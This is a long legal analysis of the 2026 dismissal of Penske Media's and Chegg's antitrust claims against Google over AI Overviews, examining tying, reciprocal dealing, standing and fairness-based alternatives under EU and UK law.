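The last of these is the weakest, because a chatbot such as ChatGPT differs from a paragraph at the top of a results page. Judge Mehta made this distinction in March 2026, when he ruled against the local newspapers in *Helena World Chronicle, LLC v. Google LLC* (US District Court for the District of Columbia). He wrote that the Gemini chatbot may well be a separate product, but that AI Overviews are a feature of search.

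Google pointed out that other search companies also combine links with AI answers. If nobody finds it worthwhile to sell two things separately, they are probably one product. Penske objected that Google was relying on a fact outside the complaint, and that some search engines don't combine links with AI answers.

Penske also had a recent precedent from October 2025, when a federal judge in California let Yelp, the review site, proceed with a claim that Google ties its own local search results to its search engine. Both cases concern what Google puts at the top of the page, but local search is easier to recognize as a product, since people go to Yelp specifically to look for restaurants and plumbers.

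### How Judge Mehta decided

The local newspapers first described their tie as search traffic in exchange for news content. Press Gazette reported that the judge answered that a sale conditioned on getting something back is "simply not a tying arrangement". The newspapers then described a tie between search and AI Overviews, but he found that the two were one product. A results page may contain links, advertisements, maps and AI answers, and he found it hard to imagine demand for one of these separate from demand for the whole page. He wrote that if AI Overviews were a separate product, potentially every other type of result would be too.

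That consequence is less alarming than it sounds. People already use Google Maps as a product without searching the web, and the court in the Yelp case treated local search in much the same way. Calling something a separate product doesn't make it illegal to include, because a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of its claim. But more suits over new features would get past the first stage, and a judge could reasonably worry about that.

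Penske had stated its claim more carefully than the newspapers, but it lost on the same point in September. According to Press Gazette, the judge reasoned that if people had a separate demand for ordinary results, they would scroll past the AI answer to reach them. But Penske had alleged that a person satisfied with the AI Overview has "little reason" to visit another website. The judge took this to show that people have "a general demand for information" and do not care how they get it. On that reasoning, search and AI Overviews had the same use, answering questions.

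### Does the inference hold?

It's risky to infer what people would choose from what they do when they have no choice. Patients at the hospital in *Jefferson Parish* who accepted the anesthesiologist on duty might still have wanted to pick their own. Similarly, a person who reads the AI Overview at the top of the page might have switched it off if Google had offered that setting.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the hospital barred outside anesthesiologists, while Google leaves the links on the page. Scrolling to them takes a second, so if people don't bother, that is some evidence that they don't want the links very much. But some people in the Pew study did click ordinary results on pages with an AI Overview. Under the legal test, enough people must want the products separately, but they don't have to be a majority.

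The judge's point about "use" is less convincing. Buses and taxis both get people across town, but they are separate products. If users don't mind whether an answer comes from an AI Overview or a link, the two may be substitutes, and substitutes can be separate products. Users' indifference better supports a different objection to Penske's claim, that Google isn't forcing anything on people who don't mind having it.

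The judge called his reading "the more plausible inference", but the D.C. Circuit said in *Banneker Ventures v. Graham* (2015) that a complaint survives at this stage if both sides' explanations are plausible. This could be Penske's best argument on appeal for reviving the tying claim, especially as courts usually treat whether two products are separate as a question of fact.

The judge's conclusion is still easy to understand given the complaint. Penske needed to say both that AI Overviews satisfy readers, because that was how it lost traffic, and that readers want something else. Someone who wants to know when Osbourne died may stop at the AI Overview, while someone who wants to read Grow's recollections of him will probably click anyway. Penske mostly lost readers of the first kind, who are the least likely to show a separate demand for links.

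### What Penske could have pleaded

Penske Media listed the kinds of evidence that courts accept: customers' requests for separate products, competitors that offer them separately, practices in similar markets and the defendant's own past practice. It had material on competitors and on Google's past practice, but much less on what Google's users had asked for.

Some of that was publicly available. Penske could have described browser extensions that hide AI Overviews and counted their users. It could have commissioned a survey asking people whether they would turn AI Overviews off, and for which kinds of search. It could have used Pew's figures, published five months before it amended its complaint, to show that some people go past the AI answer. DuckDuckGo's setting was useful evidence too, but Penske cited the setting's help page in a footnote to its brief, and a brief can't add facts to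 a complaint.

Google's "Web" filter, introduced in the same month as AI Overviews, shows a page of links without AI answers. The filter suggests that Google saw some demand for links alone, but it also undermines Penske's claim that users can't get links without AI answers. Penske could have replied that the filter is a poor substitute for a permanent setting, because people have to select it after they search.

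The strongest evidence would be Google's own records of how often people use the filter and of any tests in which Google hid AI Overviews from some users. Penske could have demanded those records only if its case had survived, and they might not have helped. Few people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment noticed when the extension hid AI Overviews, which looks a lot like the indifference the judge described.

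Penske Media had asked to amend its complaint if the judge found its claims lacking, noting that it hadn't yet been able to revise the tying claim in response to Google's arguments. The dismissal was without prejudice, so Penske could try again with a better-supported version. A new complaint would still have to show that users were forced to take AI Overviews and that publishers lost a substantial amount of business as a result. On the loss of business, Penske had cited a projection that publishers could lose up to $2 billion in advertising revenue.

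Even then, Google could probably raise the improvement defence again. Courts condemn some ties automatically, but in *Microsoft* the D.C. Circuit refused to do so for a browser built into an operating system, because combining software can produce something better than the separate parts. It sent the tying claim back to the trial court to weigh the benefits against the harm, but the government dropped the claim before the court did so. If Judge Mehta took the same approach to AI Overviews, Penske would have to show that the harm from putting them on the results page outweighs their value to users.

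## Was there a bargain between Google and publishers?

Judge Mehta found that Penske and Chegg hadn't plausibly alleged a bargain with Google. Publishers leave their pages open to Google and Google sends them visitors, but he saw nothing to suggest that either side had promised the other anything. That finding ended the companies' central claim, coercive reciprocal dealing.

### The "fundamental fair exchange"

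Penske took its account of the bargain from Google's own words. The phrase "fundamental fair exchange between Google and the web" comes from Google's *Setting the record straight on news*, a blog post about how the company treats publishers. In this exchange, Google crawls websites and links to them, and the websites gain visitors. Google similarly told Australia's competition regulator that it shouldn't have to pay for links and short previews in Search because "a fair value exchange already exists" there.

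These statements help Penske less than they seem to, because in the same blog post Google called the traffic "free", which isn't how people usually describe something they are selling. Still, it's awkward for a company to point to a fair exchange when publishers want money and then deny making any deal when they sue. Google still uses similar language. In a June 2026 policy paper, it wrote of new "value exchange models" with publishers, as Brooker (2026) reported in *Google accepts need for ‘new value exchange’ with publishers*.

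Penske says that Google changed the terms when it brought AI into Search, and that Google now sends visitors only to publishers that also let it use their pages for AI.

Google ridiculed this in its last brief before the hearing, saying Penske was relying on "some unspoken, unwritten 'bargain'" that apparently forbade improvements to Search if they lowered Penske's traffic, according to MLex's *Google files reply supporting dismissal of Penske Media's US antitrust claims* (2026). Penske's claim was narrower, since it objected to the new condition and not to every loss of traffic. But Google was fair to call the bargain unspoken and unwritten, and the lack of explicit terms turned out to matter.

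### What coercive reciprocal dealing requires

The antitrust scholar John Newman said in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Creative Approach Behind Penske’s AI Lawsuit* (2025) that federal enforcers used the theory of reciprocal dealing against large conglomerates in the 1960s. The best-known case is *FTC v. Consolidated Foods* (1965). Consolidated, a food wholesaler and retailer, bought Gentry, a maker of dried onion and garlic. It then pressed the food manufacturers that supplied it to buy seasoning from Gentry. The Supreme Court held that the purchase of Gentry broke the law.

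That was a merger case, so the government only had to show that the purchase was likely to lead to reciprocal buying that harmed competition. Penske was suing over conduct, and section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an actual agreement.

Penske Media took its definition of coercive dealing from a 1990 appeals court decision, *Key Enterprises v. Venice Hospital*, which the court later vacated for other reasons. Coercive dealing occurs when one party has enough market power to make another treat it better than a free market would, and the other complies. Penske's claim required an agreement, market power, coercion and an effect on a substantial amount of commerce.

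**Market power** was the easiest of these, given the 2024 ruling that Google monopolized search. Google objected that Penske had defined the market as "search referral traffic", which Google doesn't sell, and that publishers can also find readers through social media. Penske replied that courts recognize markets where nobody pays in money. It also said that publishers can't easily replace people who search, who are looking for something specific, with people scrolling through social media.

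As evidence of coercion, Penske pointed to internal Google documents from the government's case that described publishers as facing a "forced choice". Google said any pressure came from other publishers competing for the same readers. That pressure is real, but losing clicks to another magazine would hurt Rolling Stone so much only because Google controls most of the clicks the two magazines compete for.

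The effect on commerce that Penske had to show depended on which legal test applied. Courts treat some tying arrangements as automatically illegal if they affect more than a trivial amount of business, and the Supreme Court once found $200,000 enough. Penske spends hundreds of millions of dollars on content, so it would easily meet that test. Google wanted the judge to apply the "rule of reason" instead, which requires a plaintiff to show that an arrangement harms competition overall. Penske said it could meet either test.

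The agreement was the hardest part to establish. Google said it had never promised anyone traffic and can't make people click on links. Penske answered that Google's side of the deal was to list pages where people would find them, not to guarantee clicks. That's a more sensible version of the bargain, but Google tells site owners that it doesn't guarantee to crawl, index or show their pages, even if they follow all of its guidelines.

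Google also cited two cases in which one company had bought from another to "maintain good relations" or to "curry favor". The courts treated those purchases as the buyer's own decision, because a buyer who hopes a customer will return the favour hasn't made an agreement with that customer. Penske replied that both courts had ruled on a full record of evidence.

Penske knew about this gap early. On 6 November 2025, Google argued that neither Chegg nor Penske had even alleged the agreement that such a claim requires, according to *Penske Media fails to show reciprocal dealing in US AI search case* (Whitford, 2025). Penske amended its complaint the next month and could have added any emails, meetings or negotiations with Google. Unlike victims of a secret cartel, who need evidence from the cartel's files, Penske would have known about a deal with Google first-hand.

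### Can Google refuse to deal on Penske's terms?

Google also argued that it has no obligation to index publishers' content on terms they prefer. It relied on *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004).

A telecoms law required Verizon to let rival phone companies use parts of its local network. Trinko, a law firm that bought its phone service from one of those rivals, said Verizon had filled the rival's orders badly in order to drive away its customers. The Supreme Court held that this didn't break antitrust law, because even a monopolist is generally free to choose whom it deals with. If companies had to share what they had built, they might invest less in building it, and judges would have to set the terms of sharing.

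Even if Google can drop Rolling Stone from its search index altogether, it doesn't follow, as the argument claims, that Google can also set conditions for keeping the magazine there, because a company that is free to sell nothing can still break the law by tying.

Penske Media's main reply was that it was challenging the conditions Google placed on their dealings, not a refusal to deal. It again cited Judge Brinkema's advertising ruling, which rejected an argument very similar to Google's. She wrote that even if a condition can be described as a conditional refusal, a court shouldn't assess it as a simple refusal to deal with a rival.

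Penske's fallback argument relied on an exception to *Trinko* that comes from *Aspen Skiing* (1985). In that case, the owner of three of Aspen's four ski mountains had for years sold a joint pass with the owner of the fourth. It then ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full price. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against it, partly because it had abandoned a voluntary and apparently profitable arrangement. Penske said that Google had also ended a long course of dealing.

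The comparison is strained, because Google still lists Rolling Stone. The exception also concerns dealings with rivals, and Penske had just told the judge that it was Google's supplier and "not a horizontal rival". Penske did say elsewhere that AI Overviews compete with its magazines for readers. That helps its fallback argument, but its main reply works best if Penske is a supplier.

Judge Mehta doesn't appear to have chosen between these positions. The reciprocal dealing claim failed before he needed to.

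### The warning in March

On 20 March 2026 the judge dismissed a suit by Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, local publishers in Arkansas and Mississippi. They had described a "transactional arrangement" in which they supplied news and Google supplied traffic. In his opinion for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, he called this a legal conclusion presented as a fact. The newspapers hadn't alleged any written or oral agreement, and they had called themselves "unwitting suppliers", which is hard to reconcile with agreeing to a sale. At most, he wrote, publishers make their pages available "in the hope" that people will click.

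Another of the judge's objections was weaker. The newspapers said that they sold content to Google and bought traffic from it. The judge thought this was impossible because traffic would be both the thing they bought and the payment for it. But in barter each side is both a buyer and a seller. A farmer who swaps eggs for milk is selling eggs and buying milk, with the eggs as payment.

The judge also discussed sellers who insist that a customer supply something in return. He cited a leading antitrust treatise by Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp, which says that courts have never treated this practice as automatically illegal and have attributed it to "hard bargaining". The practice could harm competition if it kept supplies from the seller's rivals. He wrote in a footnote that nobody had alleged this here and that Bing and DuckDuckGo could get the same news.

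Chegg and Penske, which asked for a hearing after this ruling, explicitly pleaded reciprocal dealing, whereas the newspapers had tried to fit the exchange into a tying claim. Penske also described buyers that pay for content to use in AI and said that Google's free supply put its AI rivals at a disadvantage, which partly answered the footnote.

Chegg had argued that in a competitive market it could refuse to deal with Google and rely on other search engines, according to MLex's *Chegg urges US judge to reject Google's move to dismiss antitrust case* (2025). That explains why Chegg might accept bad terms, but still leaves open the main question of when or how the two companies agreed on any.

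### "An expectation is not an agreement"

At the August hearing, Google's lawyers dismissed the supposed deal as a "vague historical course of dealing", according to Search Engine Journal, which cited Kint's posts. A course of dealing is how two parties have behaved in earlier transactions. Courts mostly use it to interpret existing agreements, but Penske wanted the judge to infer an agreement from it.

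In September the judge declined to find a bargain. According to the ruling, as quoted by Press Gazette, the publishers had alleged only an "expectation" that Google would send them traffic if they made their content free. "But an expectation is not an agreement," he wrote. "It is simply how a general search engine works." He found no communication in which the two sides appeared to agree to a transaction.

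The judge accepted that an agreement can be implied, but said that the parties' history must at least supply its essential terms, such as price or quantity. Penske came closest by alleging that Google had access to its pages at a price of zero. He thought it more plausible that publishers had put up with free crawling because they wanted the visitors than that they had agreed on that price with Google.

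Penske also relied on Google's advice to site owners that good content tends to do well in Search. The judge saw no promise in that advice, because Google doesn't say that a site will get visitors or how many.

Finally, he called the theory "entirely implausible" because it would give Google a contract with every site it indexes, and so with billions of publishers. Limiting the theory to publishers of "quality" content wouldn't help, he wrote, because there is no objective way to tell which publishers those are.

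### Can conduct alone make an agreement?

People often make agreements through their conduct, without stating the terms. Someone who gets a haircut at a barbershop has agreed to pay for it, even if nobody mentions a price. Section 1 of the Sherman Act also doesn't require a contract that a court would enforce. If it did, it could never apply to cartels, because courts don't enforce their agreements.

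The Supreme Court inferred an agreement largely from conduct in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of two cinema chains sent each of eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients. He demanded that they impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas that showed their films later, and they broadly did so. The Court had no direct evidence that the distributors had discussed the plan with one another, but it found that each knew the plan would work only if the others joined.

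If the judge meant that every section 1 agreement needs a price and a quantity, he asked for too much. But Penske said that publishers were trading content to Google for traffic, so it's reasonable to ask Penske what each side had to deliver.

A more serious obstacle for Penske is *United States v. Colgate* (1919). Colgate, the soap maker, told shops what prices to charge and refused to supply those that charged less. The Supreme Court held that a company may announce its terms in advance and refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't follow them. Later decisions have narrowed this rule, but a shop that only complies with an announced policy still hasn't necessarily agreed to anything. Google's position before 2026 looked much like Colgate's, because it told publishers how crawling worked and they could accept this or leave.

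Google has itself benefited from a court treating a website owner's failure to opt out as permission. In *Field v. Google* (2006), the writer Blake Field sued for copyright infringement because Google offered users stored copies of his pages. Field knew he could prevent this with a tag but chose not to use it, and a federal court in Nevada held that he had given Google an implied licence.

Penske could argue that leaving a site open to Googlebot for twenty years can amount to a deal, just as leaving out a tag can amount to a licence. But a licence can be one-sided. Field let Google copy his pages, and Google owed him nothing in return. Judge Mehta described publishers' position in similar terms.

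The judge's point about billions of contracts is less persuasive. Google already has terms of service with billions of users, so the number alone doesn't make a contract implausible. An abandoned blog would support his view better. Googlebot crawls it just as it crawls Rolling Stone, though nobody at the blog has decided anything. If the only evidence of a deal is that Google crawled a site and its owner didn't object, then the blog has the same deal as Rolling Stone.

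He also reasoned that publishers stay open to crawling out of "independent" self-interest. Self-interest doesn't rule out a bargain, because it's the usual reason for making one. But the word "independent" matters, because a publisher can allow crawling in the expectation that Google will send it readers, without Google having promised to keep doing so. Rolling Stone does give Google something valuable in return, which makes a bargain easier to imagine, but there would still need to be some sign that Google had committed itself.

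Penske might find a bargain in Google's tools for publishers. The local newspapers alleged that anyone using Search Console or Publisher Center, a similar tool, had to grant Google a perpetual, royalty-free licence to the content they submitted. That would at least be a written agreement with a price of zero. But a licence for submitted content might not cover pages that Googlebot collects by itself, and Penske would still have to show that Google promised search listings in return.

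### Can Google coerce publishers without an agreement?

In the ordinary sense of "can", a company that controls most of a publisher's traffic clearly can change its policy overnight, and the publisher may have to accept the change without being asked for its consent.

Under section 1, pressure and agreement are separate questions. In *Perma Life Mufflers v. International Parts* (1968), Midas dealers sued over restrictions in franchise contracts that they said they had accepted unwillingly. The Supreme Court held that their reluctance didn't prevent them from suing. So Penske didn't have to show that it accepted Google's terms willingly. But the Midas dealers had signed contracts, and a plaintiff who was pressured must still show that there was an agreement.

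Penske brought its reciprocal dealing claims under both section 1 and section 2 of the Sherman Act (PPC Land, 2026), and the judge rejected them together for lack of an agreement. Section 1 clearly requires an agreement, but a monopolist can violate section 2 by acting alone. Penske could therefore argue that, under section 2, it was enough for Google to impose the condition, whether or not publishers had agreed to it.

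In *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google*, Singh and Scott Morton (2025) propose building a case on section 2 from the start. They treat AI Overviews as a decisive break from an arrangement that had benefited both Google and publishers, and base their case on Google's power as a buyer of content. That case wouldn't require proving a contract with each publisher.

It would still meet resistance, and not only over standing. The more Penske describes Google as acting alone, the more its complaint resembles the ones that *Trinko* rules out. To avoid that, Penske has to focus on the condition, which can exist even if Google never promised anything in return. Penske has better evidence for a condition than for a bargain, because the judge himself found in 2025 that publishers couldn't refuse AI Overviews while letting Google crawl their pages for search.

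## Why was unfairness not enough under the Sherman Act?

Unfairness wasn't enough because the Sherman Act protects competition, and a powerful company can treat its suppliers badly without damaging competition. Judge Mehta doesn't seem to have changed his mind about publishers between August and September. His ruling, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, referred to journalists, educators and other creators "whose content Google takes and repurposes without compensation", which is about as critical of Google as anything he reportedly said at the hearing.

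### From the remark to the ruling

At the hearing the judge could talk about the publishers' situation as a whole, but in the ruling he had to check whether the complaints gave facts to support every element of each claim. Reciprocal dealing requires an agreement, tying requires two separate products, and a monopoly maintenance claim requires a plaintiff with standing. He found that each of these was missing. The publishers' central claims, he wrote, "fail to get out of the starting gate", a phrase that *Google Beats Online Publishers' AI Overviews Antitrust Suit* (Clough, 2026) quotes at the top of the story.

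Unfairness is not an element of any of these claims, so the judge could still believe what he said in August and dismiss them all. According to The Business Times, he wrote that antitrust laws don't substitute for legislators' power to address economic harm that innovation may cause.

Judges often say this, but the division between courts and legislators is less clear than it suggests. In 1890 Congress passed a very short statute that banned restraints of trade and monopolization, and it left judges to work out what those words cover. Most of the rules that defeated Penske, including the one on standing, come from court decisions rather than the statute's text, so judges could have drawn them differently. Judge Mehta was not free to change the most important ones, because they come from courts above his.

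Some other countries have passed laws specifically about platforms and news publishers. Australia passed a law in 2021 that pushes large platforms to negotiate with news publishers. After Canada passed a similar law in 2023, Google agreed to pay Canadian publishers C$100 million a year. In the US, a bill to let news publishers bargain with platforms as a group passed a Senate committee in 2022 but went no further.

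### Harm to a competitor and harm to competition

The best-known statement of the principle comes from a dispute over generic cigarettes. In 1980 Liggett, a small tobacco company, began selling cigarettes in plain packets for about 30% less than the big brands. Brown & Williamson, a larger rival, brought out its own generics in 1984 and offered wholesalers rebates so large that Liggett accused it of selling at a loss. Liggett said the aim was to pressure it into raising its prices, so that smokers would have less reason to switch from expensive brands. A jury awarded Liggett $49.6 million, which the law tripled, but the trial judge threw out the verdict.

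The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge in *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993). It accepted that a jury could find Brown & Williamson had sold below cost for about 18 months to discipline Liggett. But smokers gain from prices below cost unless the seller can later charge enough extra to recover its losses, and the Court saw no reasonable prospect that Brown & Williamson could do so. It wrote that even "an act of pure malice" by one competitor against another doesn't break the antitrust laws without something more, because those laws "do not create a federal law of unfair competition".

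Liggett had sued under a price discrimination statute, but the Court applied the same reasoning to the Sherman Act.

Suppose a new music magazine hires better interviewers and takes half of Rolling Stone's readers. Rolling Stone might go out of business, but competition is working as it should, and readers are better off. Now suppose Google pays phone makers to set its search engine as the default, so that rivals can't reach enough users to improve. This harms competition even if Rolling Stone doesn't lose a single visitor. The judge found in 2024 that Google had done roughly this.

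AI Overviews are harder to classify. Rolling Stone loses readers to a product that many of them apparently find convenient, which resembles the first case. But Google makes that product partly from Rolling Stone's own articles, and the monopoly in the second case let Google get them on its own terms. Penske had to show harm to competition, which meant showing an effect beyond its own losses. For example, people might be stuck with a worse search engine because rivals can't challenge Google, or publishers in general might be selling to a single buyer that sets the price.

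The judge's sense of unfairness had some relevance, because a customer that gets for free what a supplier charges others millions for probably has market power. But the Sherman Act doesn't forbid having that power or using it to get a bargain.

### Was Google about to take over publishing?

Penske and Chegg also tried to link their losses to harm to competition by claiming that Google was attempting to monopolize publishing itself. If so, publishers would be Google's competitors in the threatened market, and the standing problem would have been much smaller.

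The Supreme Court set the test for attempted monopolization in *Spectrum Sports v. McQuillan* (1993). It rejected a rule, then followed in California and nearby states, that let juries infer an attempt to monopolize from a company's unfair or predatory conduct. The Court held that a plaintiff must show anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolize, and a dangerous probability of success. Courts can't judge that probability without first defining a market and looking at the company's power in it.

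Penske's claim failed for lack of a plausible market. Penske defined the market as online publishing, a definition the judge called "sweeping". He wrote that even if he accepted it, it would make Penske's theory implausible, and that Penske did "not even attempt to quantify Google's market share". Chegg's claim also failed for lack of a plausible market, and the judge added that Chegg hadn't shown a dangerous probability that Google would monopolize any market in which Chegg takes part.

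A broad market definition hurts Penske because it adds competitors. Online publishing could include newspapers, magazines, encyclopedias, recipe sites and millions of blogs, and Google's share would be hard to measure and perhaps small. Penske could have chosen a narrower market, such as celebrity news, but it would then have needed facts to show that readers treat AI Overviews as a kind of celebrity news and that Google was close to dominating that market. Such a monopoly would be unusual because Google would still depend on magazines for the interviews.

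The monopoly leveraging claim failed along with this one. Some courts once let a plaintiff win by showing that a company had used a monopoly in one market to gain an advantage in another. In *Trinko*, the 2004 case about Verizon's phone network, the Supreme Court said in a footnote that the plaintiff must also show a dangerous probability of monopolizing the second market. Google may well have an unfair advantage in digital publishing, but the claim would still have failed without a threat of monopoly there. Engadget's *Judge dismisses lawsuits claiming Google's AI Overviews siphon web traffic* left out this requirement when it summed up the ruling as a finding that neither company had convincingly argued that Google was seeking an unfair advantage in that market.

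### The claim closest to fairness

Penske asked the court to decide something like fairness in only one of its claims, unjust enrichment. That state-law claim lets a court order a defendant to give up a benefit that would be unjust to keep.

Judge Mehta didn't decide the state claim. A federal court can hear a state claim that accompanies a federal one, but it usually leaves the state claim to the state courts once the federal claims are gone. Mehta did the same after weighing what Search Engine Journal quotes as "judicial economy, convenience, and fairness to litigants", where "fairness" concerns which court should hear the case.

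Penske could therefore take the claim to a state court. Google had argued that the claim lacked the necessary elements of fraud, coercion or mistaken transfer, according to The Fashion Law. Penske would most obviously argue coercion, which wouldn't require it to prove a bargain with Google. But federal copyright law overrides state claims that amount to complaints about copying. Penske would have to explain why its claim is about something else, presumably the pressure Google used to get the content. Its argument about lost licence fees sounds a lot like a copyright complaint.

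### Laws that do test for fairness

Several laws outside the Sherman Act use fairness as a standard.

| Law | Who can act | What they must show | Action on Google's AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act | Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | An unfair method of competition | No public case as of October 2026 |
| Article 102(a) of the EU treaty | The European Commission, national authorities, and private parties in national courts | A dominant company imposed unfair prices or conditions | Commission investigation opened in December 2025 |
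| UK Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 | The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA); publishers can sue if Google breaks an order | Google has strategic market status, and the order is a proportionate way to secure fair dealing or another permitted aim | Order issued in June 2026 |

When Congress passed the FTC Act in 1914, it did roughly what Judge Mehta says is a legislature's job. It thought courts were reading the Sherman Act too narrowly, so it banned "unfair methods of competition" and created the FTC to decide what those were. The Supreme Court confirmed in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson* (1972) that the agency can act against conduct that breaks no other antitrust law. In a 2022 policy statement, the FTC listed coercive and exploitative uses of economic power among its targets, which fits Penske's account of Google quite well.

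Penske couldn't sue under this law, because Congress gave private companies no right to enforce it. Courts have also limited the FTC's power to enforce it. The closest precedent concerns the *Official Airline Guide*, a timetable that travel agents relied on before computer booking. Its publisher listed the connecting flights of large airlines but not those of small commuter airlines, which lost passengers as a result. The FTC found this unfair, but a federal appeals court overturned the decision in 1980. The court held that because the publisher wasn't in the airline business, it could decide for itself how to list airlines, even if it had a monopoly and its choice was arbitrary.

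Like the timetable's publisher, Google runs a listing that other businesses can't do without. But Google also competes for the attention of the people using its listing, and it had attached a condition to being listed. Both differences would help the FTC in a case against Google. The FTC could order Google to stop, but it couldn't get publishers triple damages.

Under the Sherman Act, a company that won its monopoly lawfully can charge whatever customers will pay. Article 102 of the EU treaty, by contrast, forbids a dominant company from abusing its position, and paragraph (a) gives imposing "unfair purchase or selling prices or other unfair trading conditions" as an example of abuse. Exploiting a supplier can therefore be illegal under EU law even if no rival suffers.

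The courts have rarely used the phrase "purchase prices", though it seems to fit a complaint that Google pays nothing. In *CICCE v Commission* (1985), film-makers complained that French television channels paid too little for films. The Commission rejected the complaint, partly because films differ so much in value that it had no common standard for a fair price, and the European Court of Justice upheld that decision. Publishers' articles, such as an interview with Ozzy Osbourne and a review of earbuds, would raise the same problem.

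The part about trading conditions is more useful to publishers. *BRT v SABAM* (1974) concerned a Belgian society that collected royalties for composers and made its members hand over very broad rights, including rights in future works. The court said a dominant society abuses its position if it imposes obligations that aren't absolutely necessary for its purpose and that unfairly restrict its members' freedom. Google's new opt-out switch shows that it can list Rolling Stone's pages without using them in AI answers, so permission for AI isn't necessary for search.

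The Commission opened its investigation in December 2025. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode without appropriate compensation, and without letting them refuse while staying in Search. It is also examining whether Google gives itself better access to content than rival AI developers get, which is closer to Penske's monopoly maintenance claim. The investigation has no deadline, and the Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

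Such a case might go the way one did in France. In 2020 the French competition authority ordered Google to negotiate with news publishers over payment for previews of their articles. Google had told them to license the previews for free or lose them, which the authority considered probably an unfair trading condition. It fined Google €500 million in 2021 for not negotiating in good faith and another €250 million in 2024, partly because Google had trained its Bard chatbot on publishers' articles without telling them. Unlike Penske, though, the French publishers had a right, created by EU legislators in 2019, to charge for online uses of their articles.

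In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can write rules for a designated company without proving a violation, so the questions about agreements and standing that ended the American suits did not arise. Its June order gives publishers control over how their content is used for AI.

The order doesn't require Google to pay. The CMA could require fair payment terms in a later order. If Google broke that order and the two sides still couldn't agree, each could submit a final offer, and the CMA would choose one. An unreasonable offer is likely to lose, so each side has reason to make a sensible one. This is a practical way to price articles, though the CMA would still have to decide which offer was fairer.

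A drawback of the British and European approaches is that a company may hold back features people would like if it can't tell in advance what a regulator will call unfair. US courts worry about this a great deal, which is partly why they require harm to competition before they intervene.

### A government case about Google's power as a buyer

Madhavi Singh and Fiona Scott Morton had already proposed a case based on Google's power as a buyer. Two weeks after the dismissals, Singh (2026) returned to the idea in *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI*, arguing that the judge had rejected only the theories the publishers chose.

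The main change is in what Google allegedly tied together. Penske had said that Google ties search traffic to AI permission, and AI Overviews to search. Singh points out that Google acquires content for two uses, which are indexing and AI training and grounding. On this view, Google is a buyer that takes content for indexing only if it also gets it for AI training and grounding.

This would avoid many of the problems with Penske's case. It wouldn't matter whether Google promised anyone traffic. It would also matter little whether people think of AI Overviews and search as one product, because the question would be whether publishers can sell indexing rights and AI rights separately. The licences that OpenAI and Amazon have bought suggest they can. Publishers would also be the direct victims, because they are the sellers in the market where Google has power.

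The Sherman Act does protect sellers. In *Mandeville Island Farms v. American Crystal Sugar* (1948), the Supreme Court let beet growers sue refiners that had agreed among themselves what to pay for beets. In 2022, another judge on Judge Mehta's court sided with the government and blocked Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster, because the merger would probably have lowered the advances authors receive for expected bestsellers.

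Suppose, with invented numbers, that an interview costs a magazine $500 and brings in $450 from advertising. If Google had to compete for AI rights, it might pay $100, and the magazine would make a $50 profit. If Google pays nothing, the magazine loses $50 and stops commissioning such interviews. That also harms readers, including those who would have been happy with the AI Overview.

Singh thinks the antitrust agencies are better equipped than publishers to bring a new claim on this scale. They can demand a company's documents before they sue, whereas Penske had to write its complaint without seeing Google's. The agencies also don't need to show an injury of their own, so a court couldn't dismiss their case for lack of antitrust standing.

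US law generally allows a powerful buyer to pay a low price. In *Kartell v. Blue Shield of Massachusetts* (1984), doctors objected that the state's largest health insurer made them accept its fee as full payment. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, ruled for the insurer, treating it as a buyer bargaining for a good price. He was reluctant to have courts decide which prices are too low. Google could make the same argument about publishers' content. To win under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the government would have to show that Google did something to gain or protect its power, not just that it used that power to get a bargain.

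This objection is strong against a case about money but weaker against one about the AI condition, because Blue Shield wasn't using its power over one service to obtain another. The government could also argue that Google's power over publishers comes from a search monopoly that it maintained illegally. But Judge Mehta found in 2025 that publishers' problems weren't part of that violation, so the government would need evidence that the AI condition itself shut out competitors. Like Penske, it would face doubts about whether paying publishers has weakened OpenAI or Microsoft.

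Focusing on the condition also creates a timing problem. The natural remedy would be an order letting publishers refuse AI use while staying in Search, and Google has offered them a switch to do this for AI Overviews since August. The government could ask the court to make the switch permanent and extend it to training for Search's AI features, but it couldn't collect damages for publishers. A publisher could use a government win as evidence in its own suit, though any resulting payment would probably be years away.

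### What followed the ruling

Search Engine Journal reported that the order in Penske's case was without prejudice but also final and appealable. Penske could therefore either appeal or file a new complaint. Google had wanted the judge to rule out a new complaint. According to The Fashion Law, Google argued in its first motion that Penske had copied Chegg's allegations "nearly verbatim" after Google had already challenged them, and that this showed "they cannot be cured".

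An appeal was due within 30 days, by about the end of October. No appeal or new complaint seems to have been reported by early December 2026. Antitrust plaintiffs generally have four years to sue, and AI Overviews reached all US users in May 2024, so Penske still has time to try again.

Whether Penske would do better depends on which faults it can fix. Law professor Daryl Lim had stressed that the March ruling against the local newspapers was based on flaws in their pleadings, according to Penn State Dickinson Law's *Associate Dean Daryl Lim comments on Google AI antitrust litigation*. Penske could still fix some flaws in its own pleadings, such as the vague definition of the publishing market, but it can't allege a conversation with Google that never took place.

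Penske, Chegg and Google had no immediate comment on the ruling. Jason Kint, whose trade body represents large publishers, told Press Gazette that the problem was clear without the "antitrust mumbo jumbo", since a company with an illegal monopoly was taking journalism to power its AI products. He said publishers had raised this harm in the government's search case and then in their own suits, and that "someone with authority" now had to address it. He is right that neither route worked, though no publisher testified about the harm in the government's case.

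On the day Judge Mehta dismissed Penske's suit, another ruling let Gannett, the Daily Mail and a class of digital publishers go ahead with core antitrust claims over Google's advertising technology, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Those claims don't involve AI. Publishers use Google's tools to sell their advertising space, so they are Google's customers in the market they say it damaged, which is a much more familiar position for an antitrust plaintiff.

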